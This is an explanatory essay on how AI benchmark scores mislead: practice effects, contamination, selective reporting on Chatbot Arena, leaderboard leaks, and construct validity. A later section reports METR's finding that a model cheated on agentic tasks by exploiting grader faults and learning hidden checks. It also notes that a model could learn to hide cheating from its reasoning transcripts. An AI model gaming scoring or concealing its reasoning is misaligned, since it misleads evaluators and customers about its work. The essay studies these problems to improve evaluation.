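Careful developers train models on the kind of task a benchmark tests while trying to keep the benchmark's own items out of the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The developers compared every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, some of which test exactly this kind of work, and looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with much the same content. This check can find copied items, but a model trained on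 tasks that pass it may still have had a lot of practice at the kind of work the benchmarks test.

Training toward a test is hard to call cheating. Pupils work through past exam papers, and a model that practises arithmetic gets better at arithmetic, which its customers want. There is also no clear line to enforce between test preparation and ordinary training, because a company that trains its model to answer questions politely and in full sentences has also prepared it for any test that consists of questions.

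Practice still spoils comparisons. If one model has reassembled 100,000 films and another has never seen the task, the gap between their scores may reflect only the practice. Comparisons with the human baseline have the same problem, because most people in the sample will see the event for the first time, after perhaps one worked example, while the model may have done more practice films than a person could watch in a lifetime. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a paper about the software behind the Animal-AI Olympics, explains that psychologists who study animals can't interpret an animal's result without considering its earlier training and how familiar it is with the apparatus.

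### Early evidence from fresh tests

Textbooks on machine learning have long warned against using a test more than once. If you try hundreds of versions of a program on the same test and keep the best, you will probably keep one that happens to suit those items, and its score will be higher than it would be on new ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that reuse invalidates the usual statistical guarantees because later versions are no longer independent of the test.

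Recht and other researchers checked how much training toward the test had damaged two well-known image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

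Even so, the programs ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test as on the old one. A program that was one point better on the old test was more than one point better on the new one. If years of reuse had produced programs that suited only the old pictures, the later programs' lead would have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

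Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). During each contest, teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking. A separate test, used only once, decided the final result. If teams had fitted their programs to the public test, their scores should have dropped on the final one, but the researchers found little evidence of a substantial drop. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper by people with experience of such contests, calls these results deeply surprising.

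The good news covers only the danger that teams will learn about hidden test items through their scores. Kaggle teams learned slowly this way, but a language model can be trained on a public test along with its answers. Everyone in the ImageNet contest also trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, whereas companies that build language models choose their own data and often keep it secret.

The best-known check on language models used GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned in the same style. The researchers matched the two sets on how many people could solve the problems, how many steps the solutions took, and how large the answers were. The worst-affected models scored about 8 points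 lower on the new problems. Several models from the Phi and Mistral families seemed to do worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

The researchers also measured how likely each model was to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems. Models more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore probably explained some of the variation in the gaps, but not most of it. Even the worst models could solve many of the new problems.

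A gap like this has several possible causes. The new problems may be harder in some way that nobody accounted for, or a model may have adapted to the phrasing of GSM8K without memorising any of its problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes, and proposes looking for traces of contamination in a model's internal activity. One of the models chosen to test this method is an OLMo model, whose training data is public, so anyone can search it to check the results.

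### The advantage of practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of practice on 56 open models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe training methods of this kind. They used two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers separated the two effects with this formula:

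A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + g

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used to train it, and g is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones trained with the same amount of computing.

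The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards both leads were about half a point, which could easily be chance.

As a check, the researchers gave copies of the older models some practice for the tests. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. When the researchers then trained both the originals and the copies, this gap also disappeared.

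The newer models might have memorised the items, so the researchers changed the format of the questions. In the multiple-choice format, a model gets four answers and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it gets only the question, and testers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The researchers tried both formats with MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI).

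| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 1 point | 7 points | less than 1 point |
| ARC Challenge | less than 1 point | 12 points | about 1 point |
| HellaSwag | about 1 point | 11 points | about 1 point |

A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats. The newer models had an advantage only on multiple-choice questions, so it probably came from skill at that kind of test rather than from greater knowledge. For MMLU at least, practice seems to have mattered more than contamination.

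This changes how much progress there seems to have been. The researchers drew one line through the best accuracy at each amount of computing for models from before November 2023, and another for later models. When all the models got the same practice, the improvement between the lines shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Practice also lowered the amount of computing at which an ability seemed to appear. Without practice, the older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed less than a twentieth of that. Someone measuring partial progress could easily conclude that a model lacks an ability when it only lacks practice.

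Equal practice does seem to hide some real progress, since the newer models' lead on GSM8K was a real lead in arithmetic. But the experiment undermines the belief that the newer models were better in some more general way that would carry over to tasks nobody had practised.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in models trained to reason. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with versions that other teams had trained further. Those teams had reported that the extra training added 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way, the gap almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of the further-trained versions.

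One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, so some kinds of training seem to add an ability that a little practice can't match. These were small models, though, and nobody outside the large companies can repeat the experiment on those companies' best models.

### Whether many events protect against training

A company gains little by inflating one score when there are many events. If contamination adds 30 points in one event out of ten, the mean rises by only 3 points. Preparing for ten events separately also takes about ten times as much work as preparing for one.

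This protection depends on the events going wrong independently. Suppose each event's score differs from the system's true ability by an error with variance s² (the average squared error, if errors are as often positive as negative), and the errors in any two events have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the mean:

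s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With ten events and s² = 1, the variance is 0.1 if the errors are unrelated. If r is 0.5, it's 0.55, so the ten events are worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more events hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below rs², which is 0.5 here.

If a single event's score is typically off by 5 points, the mean of ten independent events is typically off by 1.6. If the events' errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the mean is typically off by 3.7, and doubling the number of events to 20 reduces this only to 3.6. A three-point lead would be fairly good evidence if the errors were independent, but very little if they were correlated this strongly.

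Errors become correlated when one training effort raises scores in many events, as with the teacher who teaches test-taking. If only some companies do this, their systems will lead in every event for the same wrong reason. If all companies do it equally and gain 6 points in every event, the ranking will be right, but every system will look 6 points closer to human level than it is. The formula doesn't cover this case, because averaging doesn't remove an error that every system shares.

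There is evidence for both high and low values of r. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models practice with multiple-choice questions to prepare them for MMLU, and the gap closed on MMLU, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. So a single effort can affect at least three benchmarks that supposedly test different things.

The evidence for a low r comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, who gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before the practice and about 88 percent afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If the developers' own training had helped equally on every benchmark, the rankings would have agreed well from the start. Much of the unequal preparation must therefore have been specific to one benchmark or a few, and errors of that kind average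 out.

The same study helps answer the earlier question of whether machines that are good at one task tend to be good at others. A single factor accounted for 70 percent of the variance in the models' raw scores and 86 percent after equal practice. Models trained with more computing scored higher on this factor. But all 24 benchmarks use text, most are multiple-choice, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not extend to a set of events that includes vision or a robot body.

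Organisers should probably vary the format of events as well as their subject. Suppose ten events come in five formats, two events to each, and each event's error has a variance of 1. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a format and none between formats, the variance of the mean is 0.15, compared with 0.55 if all ten events share a format. Burnell and colleagues already ask for varied formats within each of their ten faculties, including multiple-choice and open questions, text and pictures, and single questions and longer exchanges. Their reason is that a quirk of the format can raise or lower a score for people as well as machines.

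### Private and replaced items

Keeping test items private is the obvious defence against contamination. Burnell and colleagues want their tests private where possible, and say many good existing benchmarks are unsuitable because they are fully public.

When organisers keep a test private, outsiders can't check the questions or the answer key, and people who have checked benchmark answer keys have often found many errors. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Organisers could also publish part of the test. If they wrote 2,000 items and published 1,000 chosen at random, outsiders could count the errors in the public half and assume that the private half has about as many.

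GSM1k's makers had to imitate a test that other people had written years earlier, so the two tests might differ in difficulty. Randomly splitting one test into public and private halves would also solve this problem, because the halves would differ in difficulty only by chance. For a system that gets 80 percent right, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Practice with the type of task would raise both scores, so a system that scores 92 percent on the public half and 80 percent on the private half has almost certainly trained on public items.

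Private test questions don't stay private. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives the questions during the test, and even a score alone reveals a little about them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and retiring the old one after each round, so that developers can use it to tune their programs.

Replacing test items is expensive mainly because new items need new human results. The organisers could save most of that cost by giving a smaller group the new items together with some old ones, then linking the two sets as exam boards do.

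A generator with new seeds can produce fresh test items with almost no effort, but it also lets companies practise without limit. Adams and colleagues seem to have welcomed this. They wanted repeatable tests partly so that researchers could run huge numbers of simulations to search for solutions, and they expected the tests to evolve as people learned more about intelligence. But their plan to follow each mastered event with a harder one works only if the practised skill is worth having, and the skill of reassembling shuffled films might not be.

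### Unannounced events

The organisers could announce 15 events and keep another five secret until every company has handed in its system, so that nobody can practise for those five. If a system beats 80 percent of people in the announced events but only 50 percent in the secret ones, practice is a likely explanation. The secret events might just be harder for machines, so the organisers should check whether other systems show the same drop.

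A secret event stays secret for only one contest and then joins the announced events. Somebody then has to design a new one and collect a human baseline for it without leaking the idea. If each contest uses five secret events, the organisers need 25 new events for five contests, which is more than the whole I-athlon list.

A surprise test can also make a system look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel tested models on a benchmark in which they had to diagnose patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. Models did badly without preparation, but after preparation with only one solved case to learn from, their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. A hospital that relied on the first result would have rejected a model that needed only a little preparation. Organisers can reduce this problem by giving people and machines the same few worked examples.

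### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, and would rather give every model more of that training. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers of later Games didn't ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

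The train-before-test method gives each model the same practice material just before the test. A model already trained on similar material gains little from it, and one that wasn't can catch up. The method doesn't address contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers can still reproduce them afterwards, so organisers would also need private test items.

Training each model before testing it is also a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 trained models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. They argue that organisers could offset the extra work by using fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree so much better after training. That would suit a multi-event benchmark poorly, because it uses many events to find where a system is weak.

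The choice of practice material matters too. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Many benchmarks have no practice material at all. Their alternative uses the test's own questions, without the answers:

1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn what kind of response the test requires.
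2. It then answers each of the other questions several times. If five out of eight attempts give the answer 42, training rewards those five, whether or not 42 is correct.

With this method, the choice of the single solved question changed the score by less than one point. Rewarding the majority answer could make a model more confident in its mistakes. The model also sees the questions before the test, so Wang and Heckel checked whether this affected the scores by training models on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

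This works only if the organisers can train the models, and some companies make that difficult for their commercial models. Organisers could make training a condition of entry, perhaps with the company doing it on its own computers while an inspector watches. A company that refused could still take part, but the organisers should note beside its result that nobody had controlled for practice.

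## Selective reporting and exploited scoring

Unlike training for a test, some ways of raising a score leave the model unchanged. The simplest is to run the test several times and publish the best result.

Suppose a company has ten variants of a model that are all equally good. Each would get 80 percent of all possible questions right, and each takes its own test of 400 questions. Luck in the choice of questions will typically move such a score by about 2 points. If the company publishes only the highest of the ten scores, that score will on average be

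μ + c × σ = 80 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 83 percent

Here μ is the true ability and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number c is how many standard deviations the luckiest variant lies above the average, and it depends only on how many variants there are.

| Equally good variants tested | c | Expected gain when the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
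| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The first few extra attempts raise the best score the most. If all the variants answer the same 400 questions, they will tend to miss the same ones, so their scores will differ less and the company will gain less by choosing the best one.

Testing on many events reduces the gain from picking the best variant, provided the same variant has to take every event. With 20 events and independent noise of 2 points in each, the mean is typically off by 0.45 points, so the best of ten variants gains about 0.7. But if the company can pick the best variant for each event, such as one for memory and another for vision, it gains about 3 points in every event and so in the mean. It could also choose between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

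Even if every company submits only one model, luck has probably raised the score of the one in first place. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls it the winner's curse, a term from economics, and points out that keeping the questions private doesn't help, because the cause is noise rather than cheating. It proposes lowering the top scores to allow for selection and publishing the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. Models whose ranks can't be separated would share a tier.

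### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that now goes by the name Arena. Users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings, much like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its chance of winning a vote is

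P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6 percent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues analysed more than two million of these comparisons, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only one after seeing the results. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and the one it made public took second place. Google tested 10 and Amazon tested 7, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from universities.

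Their estimate of the advantage is less clear. It comes from a simulation, and they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They also ran a small experiment on the real site, where they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

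LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of this. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objected that the simulation mixed up picking a lucky variant, which gives a company a rating it doesn't deserve, with picking a better variant, which is an intended use of the benchmark.

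The rating formula gives an uncertainty of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against an equally strong opponent. The best of 50 identical variants would then gain about 14 points by luck, close to the operators' figure. For the best of 10 identical variants to gain 100 points, the uncertainty would have to be about 65 points. So the operators seem to be right that luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points, and most of any such gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

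Small gains still matter when the models are this close together. The 17-point gap between the identical copies was only noise, as the operators wrote, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes the better of two results, and here the gap was worth several places. The top of the ranking can be even closer. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM found that they could change which model came first by removing two of 57,477 votes. They had searched for the two most influential votes, so removing two random votes would rarely change the leader.

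The other part of the operators' defence, that choosing a better variant is harmless, depends on what "better" means. Meta had customised the Llama 4 variant that came second to please human voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators complained that Meta should have made this clearer. More votes would not have exposed the problem, because the variant really was better at winning votes on the site. It became clear only when the operators tested the ordinary version, which people could download, and found that it did much worse.

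Both the critics and the leaderboard's operators had commercial interests. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The leaderboard began as an academic project, but its operators now sell evaluations to AI companies, and LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

### What Arena has changed

LMArena's operators pointed out that their policy had allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models since March 2024, and the *Chatbot Arena Policy* does describe such tests. But they also promised that a future version would state explicitly that every company may test multiple variants, so smaller companies may well not have known they could.

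The current policy, which Arena last updated in April 2026, does state this. A company that shows a model on Arena before general release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score. The company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that a company tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes come in. The luck that got a variant chosen doesn't carry over to new votes, so they help correct its score, but how much they help depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If a variant gained 11 points by luck from 3,000 votes, and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, about 7 of the 11 points will remain. If Arena counts only the new votes, the whole gain disappears at once.

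Companies can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, and can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried. A reader who sees a rating of 1500 therefore can't tell whether the model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

### Leaks from a hidden test

A company that takes a test repeatedly also learns about the test, and on Arena it sees the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open models together received about 30 percent. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7 percent were repeated word for word in January.

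To measure the value of training on Arena conversations, researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of those conversations in the training data. With none, the model won 23.5 percent of comparisons with a version of Llama on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena. With 70 percent, it won 49.9 percent. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU didn't improve. Arena's operators replied that another AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the model improved so much on ArenaHard and not at all on MMLU.

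Scores alone can also leak information, even if the company never learns an answer. Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A team submits random answers many times, then combines the submissions that scored above 50 percent by majority vote. Each of these matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61 percent. This gain reflects no ability, and the team would still score about 50 percent on new questions.

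Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to run a public ranking that gives away much less. The organisers choose a margin, say 1 point, and then do the following for each team:

1. They mark the team's new submission on the hidden test and keep the score to themselves.
2. They compare it with the team's best published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, they publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
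4. Otherwise, they show the team its old score again.

For example, a team's first submission scores 70.3, and the organisers publish 70. The next two score 70.9 and 69.5, and the team sees 70 both times, so it can't tell which was better. The fourth scores 71.6, which is more than a point above 70, so the organisers publish 72.

This deprives the guessing team of most of the feedback it needs. Each new best score takes more luck to beat, so the team gets useful feedback only a handful of times. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on both systems with 4,000 hidden labels. Kaggle's method at the time, which published nearly exact scores, produced a strongly inflated result. Under the Ladder, the result stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the same number of guesses, which is about 53 percent for 1,000 guesses.

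They also proved how the worst possible error grows with the number of submissions, k. For Kaggle's method it can grow with √k, and for the Ladder it grows no faster than the cube root of log k. If a team goes from 100 submissions to 10,000, √k becomes ten times as large, while the cube root of log k increases by about a quarter.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version calculates the margin from the submissions. The organisers compare the new submission with the previous best question by question, and divide the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of questions. If the two submissions disagree on a tenth of 4,000 questions, the margin is about half a point. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not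 statistically significant.

So honest teams lose little under the Ladder except feedback on small improvements. The Ladder may also explain why Roelofs and colleagues found so little damage from repeated submissions on Kaggle. A team that only checks whether its latest version clearly beats its last one already behaves much as the Ladder would require.

The Ladder doesn't remove ordinary luck, so a company that enters ten equally good variants will still end up with a score near that of the luckiest one. It also works less well if a team has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden questions needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a company has ten accounts, the organisers need about ten times as many questions as with one account.

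### When a model exploits the scoring

In both of these cases, the marking is correct. It's worse when the marking program accepts something that isn't a solution, such as a software patch that passes the checks without fixing the bug.

METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about the hidden checks or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

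The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task eight times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly twice, and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is two out of eight, or 25 percent. If the organisers leave out the cheating attempts, it is two out of four, or 50 percent. If cheating counts as success, it is six out of eight, or 75 percent. Depending on the rule, the same eight attempts can put the model's horizon below, at, or above ten hours.

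METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense if you want to know how often the model does the work you asked for. The resulting score may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. The score also depends on METR detecting the cheating, since cheating that goes unnoticed counts as success.

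Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated avoids guessing what it could have done otherwise, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative. If the model cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, they will make it look more capable than it is.

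Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The resulting figure is also far outside the range METR's tasks can measure, so it mostly reflects an extrapolation of the fitted curve to lengths where there are hardly any tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the general trend and other test results OpenAI shared that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

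Closing the loophole and running the affected tasks again would be better than any of the three rules, because the organisers would learn whether the model can do them. This takes time, and the model may find another loophole. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the organisers should give every system the same explicit rules about what is allowed. They could then report the rate of cheating next to the score, since a customer would probably want to know that a model solves 60 percent of tasks and cheats on another 20 percent.

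### Rules for a shared programme

The organisers of a multi-event benchmark could require companies to register every attempt in advance, specifying the exact version of the model and the harness. Medical journals introduced a similar rule for drug trials because companies tended to publish the trials that went well. If the organisers hold the only copy of the questions, a company can't make an unregistered attempt. In the example above, readers who know that the score is the best of ten can then allow for up to 3 points of luck, or less if some variants really were better.

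Registration makes companies give up some secrecy. A rival who sees 27 entries from Meta in one month will guess that a release is coming. The organisers could avoid most of this problem by keeping the register private until the model is out, then publishing the number of attempts with the score.

A fixed number of entries limits both luck and leaks. With noise of 2 points, the best of three equally good variants gains an average of 1.7 points from luck, compared with 4 for the best of 27. The limit has to apply to a whole company, including its subsidiaries, or the company will open more accounts. It also slows developers down, because a team that wastes an entry on a faulty setup may have to wait months for the next one. Small teams would suffer most, since they have less money for their own testing. The organisers could let anyone take practice tests at any time and restrict only the entries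 that count toward the official ranking.

The best protection against lucky scores is an independent run. The company chooses its variant however it likes, then the organisers test that variant once on new questions and publish only the second result. Earlier lucky scores don't count, whether the company tried 3 variants or 300. The organisers would also test the version that customers get, which would have caught the customised Llama 4. The second run would delay release and add expense. Running GPT-6 Astra once on ARC-AGI-3, which is only one event, could cost $17,000 or more.

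Independent runs don't stop a model from exploiting the marking program, since it can do so again in the second run. To catch this, somebody has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did and, where possible, its reasoning. Twenty events with 100 tasks each and eight attempts per task would produce 16,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than a year to read them all. But the organisers could have software flag suspicious transcripts and read a random sample of the rest. If a model cheated in 5 percent of its apparent successes, a careful reader of 60 randomly chosen successes would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case.

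Inspection requires more secrecy than the other rules do, because companies usually hide a model's full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. But OpenAI gave METR access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training its models on how that reasoning looks. If a company punished its model for reasoning that mentions cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the transcripts would look clean. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore reassuring only if the organisers know how the company trained the model.

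Companies will want to keep what inspectors learn confidential, and this can give them power over the results. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential details and didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A shared programme's entry contract could let a company remove technical secrets from a report, but not a score, the number of attempts or a finding of cheating.

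## What a high score would show

If a system honestly passes every event, on a registered attempt that inspectors have checked, you would know that it can do about 20 things at least as well as most people. To conclude that it has human-level intelligence, you would also have to believe that each event measures the ability it is named after, and that a system with those abilities can do the other things people do. A system with half the points is even harder to judge, because nobody knows how much work the other half will take.

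### Half the points and half the distance

People often talk about AGI as a destination. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there", but the figure came without a scale.

Test points don't provide a common unit of progress, because a ten-point gain may take a month on one test and years on another. Models went from almost no points to nearly full marks on FrontierMath's hardest problems in 14 months, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

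Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest a deeper reason, which is that human-level intelligence probably depends on many components working together. In their simplified example, a mind that needs ten components is badly impaired with eight and can hardly do anything with six or seven. Goertzel was building an AI system named OpenCog and had co-edited *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a book that helped spread the term.

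They then assume that for any single task, somebody can write a fairly simple program that beats the six-component system. They found this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they had learned with OpenCog.

Suppose a system with all ten components scores 100 points, one with eight scores 20, and a bundle of narrow programs with none of them scores 50 (the numbers are invented). The bundle would then outscore the system that already has most of the components.

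Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they haven't proved any of this. They advise teams not to worry much about unimpressive results along the way. This advice favors teams with unimpressive results, and it doesn't help anyone tell a nearly finished design from a bad one, since both would score low. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore suggested giving credit only to systems that can show how they learned their skills step by step. Goertzel replied that a team could build in the finished skills and have the program reveal them gradually.

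Goertzel also co-wrote the 2012 roadmap with Adams and ten others. They called a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI "practically impossible" because general intelligence varies so much from person to person, and settled for the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's goal of machines that can do most of the tasks people do for pay. The roadmap's milestones included the Wozniak coffee test and the primary school reading curriculum, which Goertzel and Wigmore had both listed a year earlier as tests that a narrow program might pass.

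The roadmap also repeats a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that if a design meets some of the requirements for general intelligence, its builders may not be able to add the rest without losing what they have. Neural networks have a well-known problem of this kind, because they tend to get worse at what they learned before when developers train them on new material. Adding lasting memory to a language model may therefore be much harder than it looks from one missing score out of ten.

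### What partial scores are good for

Progress in AI since 2011 is partly evidence against Goertzel and Wigmore's view. Their reasoning implies that a narrow program should beat an unfinished general one on any test. But general-purpose language models have overtaken specialised programs at many language tasks, and people found them useful long before anyone called them AGI. Goertzel could answer that these models are large collections of narrow skills, not partly finished minds. It's hard to see what evidence would settle that before somebody builds a human-level system.

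Partial measures have also guided research without measuring how far away the final goal was. In 2018 Google used GLUE, a set of nine tests of English sentence understanding, to show that its new language model BERT was much better than earlier ones. Other researchers quickly adopted BERT's method. They needed to know only that BERT scored higher on the same tests, not how far away full language understanding was.

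Goertzel and Wigmore's objection therefore seems weakest against the separate results, since a builder who sees a zero for memory knows what to work on. The objection applies most to the total, because people who read "57 percent of the way to AGI" may use it to estimate when AGI will arrive, and the score is no basis for that estimate.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Even a perfect score might show a system's current skill rather than its intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) distinguishes a system's skill at a given time, S(t), from the rate at which that skill grows with experience, S′(t). Wang thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

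Suppose two systems take the same planning test before and after 50 hours of practice. The first scores 80 both times, and the second improves from 30 to 70. An ordinary benchmark would rank the first system higher both times, but by Wang's standard the second is more intelligent.

In people, skill and the ability to learn usually go together. Children start with similar skills, so a ten-year-old who is far ahead in arithmetic has probably learned faster than the others. But a machine can have a skill built in, as a calculator does with arithmetic, without ever having learned anything. So a machine at the 90th percentile may have much less ability to learn than a person with the same score.

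The rate of improvement is also hard to measure. Going from 80 to 90 may be harder than going from 30 to 70, and a system that already has full marks can't raise its score. But organisers could add a few events that score how quickly systems and people learn something new during the test. Such events would fit under learning, which is already on the DeepMind list. Wang himself, who cites the I-athlon as an example of testing with many tasks, concludes that each test adds some evidence about a system's intelligence but none is conclusive.

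### Construct validity in one event

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. You can't see someone's reasoning ability directly, as you can see their height, so you need an argument that connects the score to the ability.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) work through this argument for GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They separate the phenomenon, which is what the makers want to measure, from the task and the metric. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is whether the final number exactly matches the answer key.

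In a problem of this type, a baker might sell 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the model has to find the total. A model can get this wrong without reasoning badly if it misreads "half as many", or if it correctly sets out to add 12 and 6 but writes 19. Exact matching gives both mistakes a zero, the same score as failing to see that the problem needs two steps.

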